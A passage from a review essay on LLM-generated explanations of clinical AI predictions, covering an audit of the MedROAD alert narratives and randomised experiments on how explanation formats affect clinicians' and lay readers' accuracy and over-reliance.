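Staff behaviour can be a legitimate input if the system is open about it, and the CONCERN project uses it deliberately. According to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, nurses can find it hard to justify a worry that the vital signs don't yet support. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, an earlier paper on the same idea, treats decisions such as ordering a test as signals of clinical expertise. A bullet that read "Nurses are checking this patient more often than usual" could help a nurse make the case to a doctor, but the same information would mislead if the software presented it as a measure of the patient's physiology.

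### Repairs without a second test

Boulanger fixed all four causes of false rejection and rewrote the code that prepares the SHAP values for the prompt. Each driver is now labeled as physiological or care-process, and Claude is instructed to identify care-process drivers as such. The wording of directions also changed, but the paper's descriptions of the change are inconsistent. In one passage, the new word describes the measurement, while in another, it is phrased so that nobody could mistake it for the direction of the measurement.

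Several things remain undone:

- Nobody has rerun the 180 alerts with the corrected prompt, so there is no evidence yet that the narratives improved.
- The paper recommends that the template name only inputs that raise the risk, but doesn't report making that change.
- The tested prompt lacked the vital signs, laboratory results and medications in the original design, so the full version is untested.
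- No clinician has judged whether the narratives are accurate or the recommended actions safe.

Two physicians assessed 50 cases from the previous version, MedROAD V2. That version wrote diagnoses with citations, and Boulanger argues that most of the results don't apply to the current one.

For a future trial, Boulanger favours a version that uses only the 57 physiological inputs. Its narratives could no longer describe record-keeping as physiology, and it would lose almost no accuracy. I think this is better than new labels, at least for a system meant to warn staff of something they haven't noticed. But it wouldn't fix the template, and the filters still wouldn't check the wording.

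### Looking for a second audit

A developer's report on a single system can show that an error is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. Boulanger is the paper's only author and no outside reviewer checked the narratives, so other faults may remain unfound. The paper is more believable than most self-reports because nearly all of its findings count against the system. Most of the faults come from ordinary programming, such as a removed prefix or a sort that ignores signs, so other hospitals' software could easily contain the same ones.

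The closest comparison is another retrospective study, *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), which compares a language model's explanations with SHAP values for 14 patients. The explanations matched the direction of the predicted risk in 13 of the 14 cases, and their average plausibility was 0.67 out of 1. But half of them included none of the leading SHAP inputs, and the average match was 0.17. The sample is very small, but it shows a familiar pattern in which the text fits the prediction but gives different reasons for it than SHAP does.

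Studies of authorised or deployed systems have instead measured whether clinicians understood or accepted the output. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) tested whether 30 clinicians understood SHAP values, with no narrative to check. COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis prediction system that has run in two emergency departments, uses a language model to read clinical notes and refine uncertain predictions. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) covers 1,978 of its alerts. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of them, compared with 25–30% before the hospital added the language model. These rates indicate whether clinicians accepted the alerts but do not show whether any explanation was accurate.

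The gap extends beyond these few systems. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of sepsis models for intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Most ranked inputs by importance across all patients, and few connected the explanations to clinicians' behaviour or to prospective use.

COMPOSER-LLM's developers had a suitable opportunity for an audit. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how they first ran the system silently on live patient data. Two physicians reviewed the charts behind its false alarms, and a third settled their disagreements. A hospital could use a similar silent period to compare each narrative with its SHAP table and prompt before any clinician acts on it.

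## Randomised experiments with clinicians and other readers

An accurate summary may not affect a doctor's decision, and it could even make the decision worse. To find out, researchers show different explanations to different readers, or show each reader all of the explanations in a varied order, and compare the decisions. The most useful experiments include some wrong AI answers, so that researchers can measure over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

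### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

The clinical experiment closest to the question of length is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments in all. A case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

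- a brief output, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which lists the five most likely diagnoses in order with a short reason for each
- a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis

| | Radiologists | Average length | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
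| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The remaining 24 radiologists had no AI. The step-by-step group also beat the brief-output group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the differential group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Length alone can't explain this, because the differential was slightly longer and helped little, if at all. The radiologists also had no time limit, so reading 189 words was less of a burden for them than it would be for a doctor on a busy ward.

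Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patient and explain the diagnosis step by step. They call this format "chain of thought", but it was not a raw reasoning trace. In their published example, a 59-year-old woman has a mass in her right eye socket and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The explanation states the diagnosis (an eye melanoma that has spread), gives six reasons under separate headings, and then repeats the diagnosis. It has none of the backtracking and dropped ideas that make real traces hard to read. The experiment therefore compares a well-organised page with a short paragraph, and provides little evidence on whether doctors should read traces.

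The formats also differed in content. For the same woman, the brief output mentions melanoma as the possible source of the cancer, while the differential lists five diagnoses, none of them melanoma.

### What produced the gain

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step explanations worked because they helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Their data on how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's only partly support this:

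| | AI right, explanation right | AI right, explanation wrong | AI wrong, explanation right | AI wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential (top diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanation gave the AI's wrong diagnosis far less often than those who read the differential, but about as often as those who read the brief output. The step-by-step and brief groups differed most clearly when the AI had the right diagnosis but a faulty explanation. In those cases, radiologists agreed with the AI 94% of the time after reading the step-by-step version and 81% after reading the brief one. This looks more like radiologists being persuaded by the explanation than spotting errors, although it is based on few cases.

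In this experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could usually have raised their accuracy just by persuading them to follow GPT-4 more often.

The AI was also right in 16 of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, compared with 15 in the brief output. One extra right answer could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the step-by-step group still did better than the brief-output group (P = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, accuracy was 94% with the step-by-step explanation, 96% with the differential and 90% with the brief output, and the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases. The researchers point out that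 this comparison also drops the cases in which the AI's advice made the most difference.

The lead over the brief output is also uncertain because it was not significant by the usual standard after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills (7.0 points, P = 0.081). The paper gives the same figures beside the comparison with no AI, so one of the two may be a mistake. The lead over no AI remained clear. Another 42 people agreed to take part but didn't finish, which could have biased the comparison if one format made more of them give up.

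The poor result for the differential is harder to dismiss, and it matters for anyone who wants a summary to mention rival diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was listed first in 13 cases and second in three more, yet radiologists mostly stayed with a wrong first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. A bullet such as "heart failure not excluded: no NT-proBNP result" might work differently because it gives the doctor something to check, but the experiment didn't include anything like it.

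### Acceptance of advice about blood transfusion

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three versions of AI advice on ordering blood before surgery: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical write-up. The researchers showed 63 surgeons and physicians written cases, six for each version, and asked for a decision before and after the advice. They counterbalanced the design so that no version benefited from its place in the order.

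Studies of this kind often measure acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) ÷ (advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the AI recommends four. The weight is 0 if the surgeon stays at two, 0.5 if the surgeon moves to three, and 1 if the surgeon moves to four. The formula is undefined when the surgeon's first decision matches the advice.

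Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the write-up. Residents' (doctors in specialist training) average weight of advice was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with SHAP values, and 0.73 with both SHAP values and the write-up. Senior faculty averaged 0.34, 0.57 and 0.73. In surgical departments the increase was small, from 0.48 to 0.58, and could easily be due to chance.

A higher weight is not necessarily better, because the formula doesn't account for what the patient needs. If surgeons start at two units and are advised to order four, they will order three on average with a weight of 0.5 and 3.5 with a weight of 0.75. The higher weight brings the average order half a unit closer to the right amount if the patient needs four units, but takes it half a unit further away if the patient needs two. The study's other measures were trust, satisfaction and usability, which rose and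 fell with acceptance, so they don't show whether the orders improved either.

Clinicians who received the write-up also had more to read, because they saw it in addition to the SHAP values. The experiment supports adding a written explanation, but it doesn't test whether one can replace the chart.

Some of the effect may come from readers' preference for prose. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments in which medical students and members of the public compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. They trusted Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. But once the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart, so the readers apparently liked the text rather than the method. Some of the heart specialists in the earlier interviews, however, preferred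 pictures.

### Skin diagnoses, split by right and wrong advice

An experiment can tell useful acceptance from over-reliance only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with two groups of readers. This is a different team from the one that edited reasoning traces in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here are from the December 2025 preprint.

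In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and its confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the answer, some saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by a language model, GPT-4V. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's decisions without AI:

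| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It did more harm than showing only the confidence, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant (P = 0.035).

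Whether the written explanation helps therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. Compared with confidence only, it raised readers' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, readers would be more accurate with the explanation than with confidence only whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, the explanation would lower readers' accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 3 for confidence only.

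A separate image model made the predictions, and GPT-4V then explained them. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation matched the mole's shape, colour and border to the textbook signs of melanoma. The explanations rarely invented a sign, but they often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A reader with no training could not be expected to notice this. According to Columbia University's summary of the research, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors then have to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of a wrong answer.

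The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time, while the physicians' first diagnosis without AI was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points on average. The written explanation gave the smallest gain, 17.7 points, and the AI's answer with its confidence gave the largest, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

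Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is plausible, but the stable accuracy is weak evidence for it because accuracy was so low before the advice. A physician who first diagnoses a case of Lyme disease as eczema and then switches to the AI's wrong answer has followed bad advice, but scores zero both times.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives somewhat better evidence. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. But someone who didn't know the answers to the other images would also count as deferential.

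The written explanation did help the physicians judge how far to trust their own diagnosis. Their confidence correlated moderately with their accuracy when they had the explanation (0.49), but hardly at all without AI (0.08). This is useful in primary care, where a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient.

Seeing the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis also made more physicians deferential. The increase was largest with the written explanation, at 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

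Specialists may gain more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 2.8 points higher with an AI that gave explanations than with the same kind of AI without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. Orson Xu, lead author on the *Nature Medicine* study, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

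### A full trace against its summary

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared a raw reasoning trace with a summary of it. The readers were 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each reader saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four with a correct AI answer and four with a wrong one. Readers decided whether to accept each answer and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

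The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. A reader who can solve the problem can ignore the explanation, and then the experiment doesn't test the explanation.

DeepSeek-R1 produced the traces, and GPT-4o-mini condensed them under instructions to use fewer than 250 words. Other groups saw the answer alone, an argument for the answer that a model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against it.

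| Shown to readers | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different accuracies, including 57.5% for the summary.) Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of the groups did well.

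People with the full trace judged about four percentage points more accurately than people with the summary. The gain came from accepting more right answers, though they also accepted slightly more wrong ones. The researchers did not test this difference statistically. With about 200 judgements in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 6 points in favour of the summary to 14 in favour of the trace. Detecting a four-point difference reliably would take about 300 people per group instead of 25.

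Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the group that saw arguments for and against the answer. Two differences in accuracy and acceptance were significant. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately (P = 0.032), and people who saw only the argument for it accepted more wrong answers (P = 0.017). The groups that saw the trace or the summary did not differ significantly from the comparison group on these measures, so the experiment doesn't show that condensing a trace helps or harms.

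The published example does show how condensing can change the text. The trace applies a rule about symmetry to an integral and includes a proof to check whether the rule is always valid. The summary keeps the rule but omits the check. It also introduces an error by attributing the symmetry to the function being integrated instead of to the limits of the integral. The final answer is still right, so a reader who accepted it would score a point without noticing the mistake.

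### What the false-trust figures mean

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Readers who saw the full trace accepted 54 of 100 wrong answers and 75 of 100 right ones, so their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 42% (54 of 129). Readers who saw only the answer accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers and 58 of 96 right ones, so their false trust was 47% (52 of 110).

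In these figures, the group with no explanation had the highest rate of false trust. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and after-the-fact arguments significantly increase false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high rate to readers who knew too little to judge an answer on its own. They may be right, but that would mean the explanations helped such readers.

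The share of wrong answers that people accepted doesn't support the claim much better. It was 54.0% with the full trace, 54.2% with the answer alone, and lower with the summary. It rose only when people were shown an argument for the answer, to 58.0%, and the paper reports no test of that difference. A fairer reading is that the trace led people to accept more right answers but didn't help them reject wrong ones.

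False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If readers of the trace accepted answers at the same rates but the AI was right 90% of the time, their false trust would fall from 42% to about 7%. A hospital can therefore compare false trust between two tools only if they are equally accurate.

Showing arguments for and against the AI's answer led to the lowest false trust and the fewest wrong answers accepted, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that clinicians rated two-sided rationales as more helpful. But this version could be up to 500 words, twice the limit for the summary. The arguments against also came from a model instructed to produce them. In the example, where the AI's answer was right, they list mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve the result. A clinical equivalent might warn that a normal scan "could have been misread" when nothing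 suggests that it was. Doubts taken from the trace itself, such as a missing test result, would give the clinician better reasons to hesitate.

### Layout, time and mental effort

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, compared four layouts of an explanation rather than different lengths. Twenty-two general practitioners in China each diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions, choosing from three options such as cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. Each doctor used all the layouts, with an AI that made few mistakes in some blocks and more in others.

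| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Mental load | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy was 95.5% even with the less reliable AI, which left little room for an effect. These doctors could probably have solved most of the cases without help.

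The decision tree took the least mental effort, and the flowchart took the most effort and time. The tree was the fastest layout with the more reliable AI, at 79 seconds, but it took 107 seconds with the less reliable one, while the table only rose from 85 to 91. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spend the extra time checking advice they doubt. If so, doctors may be slow to check wrong advice even in a layout they can read quickly when the AI is right.

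The highlighted text was the most popular layout, chosen by eight of the 22 doctors, and also the most trusted. They said it was familiar and kept the whole clinical context. It was also the second most tiring layout, so doctors do not always prefer the format that saves them effort.

### Where the results agree and clash

The studies had mixed results on whether a fuller explanation helps, partly because their readers differed. The lay people in the dermatology study followed a written explanation whether it was right or wrong, and those who deferred to the AI had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). The radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of experience, did best with the step-by-step explanation.

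Even among Palod and colleagues' lay readers, familiarity with a problem made a difference:

| Reader's familiarity with the problem | Correct with the trace | Correct with the summary | Correct with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| Can't solve it | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

The summary worked best for people who already knew the answer, perhaps because they could quickly compare it with their own solution. It was the worst of these three for people who partly knew how to solve the problem. The groups are small and the paper doesn't test these differences. A similar split would matter in a hospital, though, because a junior doctor may take three bullets as the whole argument, while a consultant may need them only as a reminder.

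The AI's accuracy explains another part of the disagreement. GPT-4 was better than the radiologists and the skin model was far better than the primary care physicians, so both groups gained by following the AI more. Palod and colleagues made their AI wrong half the time, so readers could not gain by indiscriminately accepting more of its answers. Many clinical alerts are less reliable than that. In Boulanger's test of MedROAD, only about 8% of alerts came before a deterioration, so an explanation that made staff accept more alerts would mostly have made them accept false alarms.

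The studies also measured different things. In the transfusion experiment, acceptance meant movement towards the advice, whether or not the advice was right. The radiology experiment measured correct diagnoses, and Palod and colleagues measured correct judgements about the AI. A persuasive explanation can score well on the first measure and badly on the last.

The results do agree that readers' opinions are a poor guide to their decisions. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. Palod and colleagues' readers found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), yet they accepted more wrong answers with it than with anything else. They found the full trace helpful only 56.5% of the time, but judged as accurately with it as with any other version. Surveys that ask clinicians whether an explanation is clear or trustworthy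 would have missed this mismatch.

### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments gave clinicians a full reasoning trace and compared it with bullet points made from that trace. Spitzer and colleagues tested clinicians but did not include a raw trace. Palod and colleagues tested both a trace and its summary, but with lay readers. The transfusion and dermatology studies tested explanations of prediction models' output, and Chu and colleagues varied only the layout.

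A randomised trial of condensed explanations would need to give every group the same AI answers, so that differences in the AI's accuracy aren't mistaken for effects of the explanation. It would also need enough wrong answers to measure over-reliance, and a realistic time limit. One group could see the ordinary bullet points, a second the same number of bullet points with the doubts and missing results kept in, a third the full trace, and a fourth only the answer.

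The trial would also have to record more than the diagnosis. In the invented case of the man who is short of breath after a hip replacement, a doctor who reads only the three supporting bullets may well diagnose the pulmonary embolism correctly, but could still order a contrast scan without checking his kidneys. None of the experiments above would have counted that mistake.
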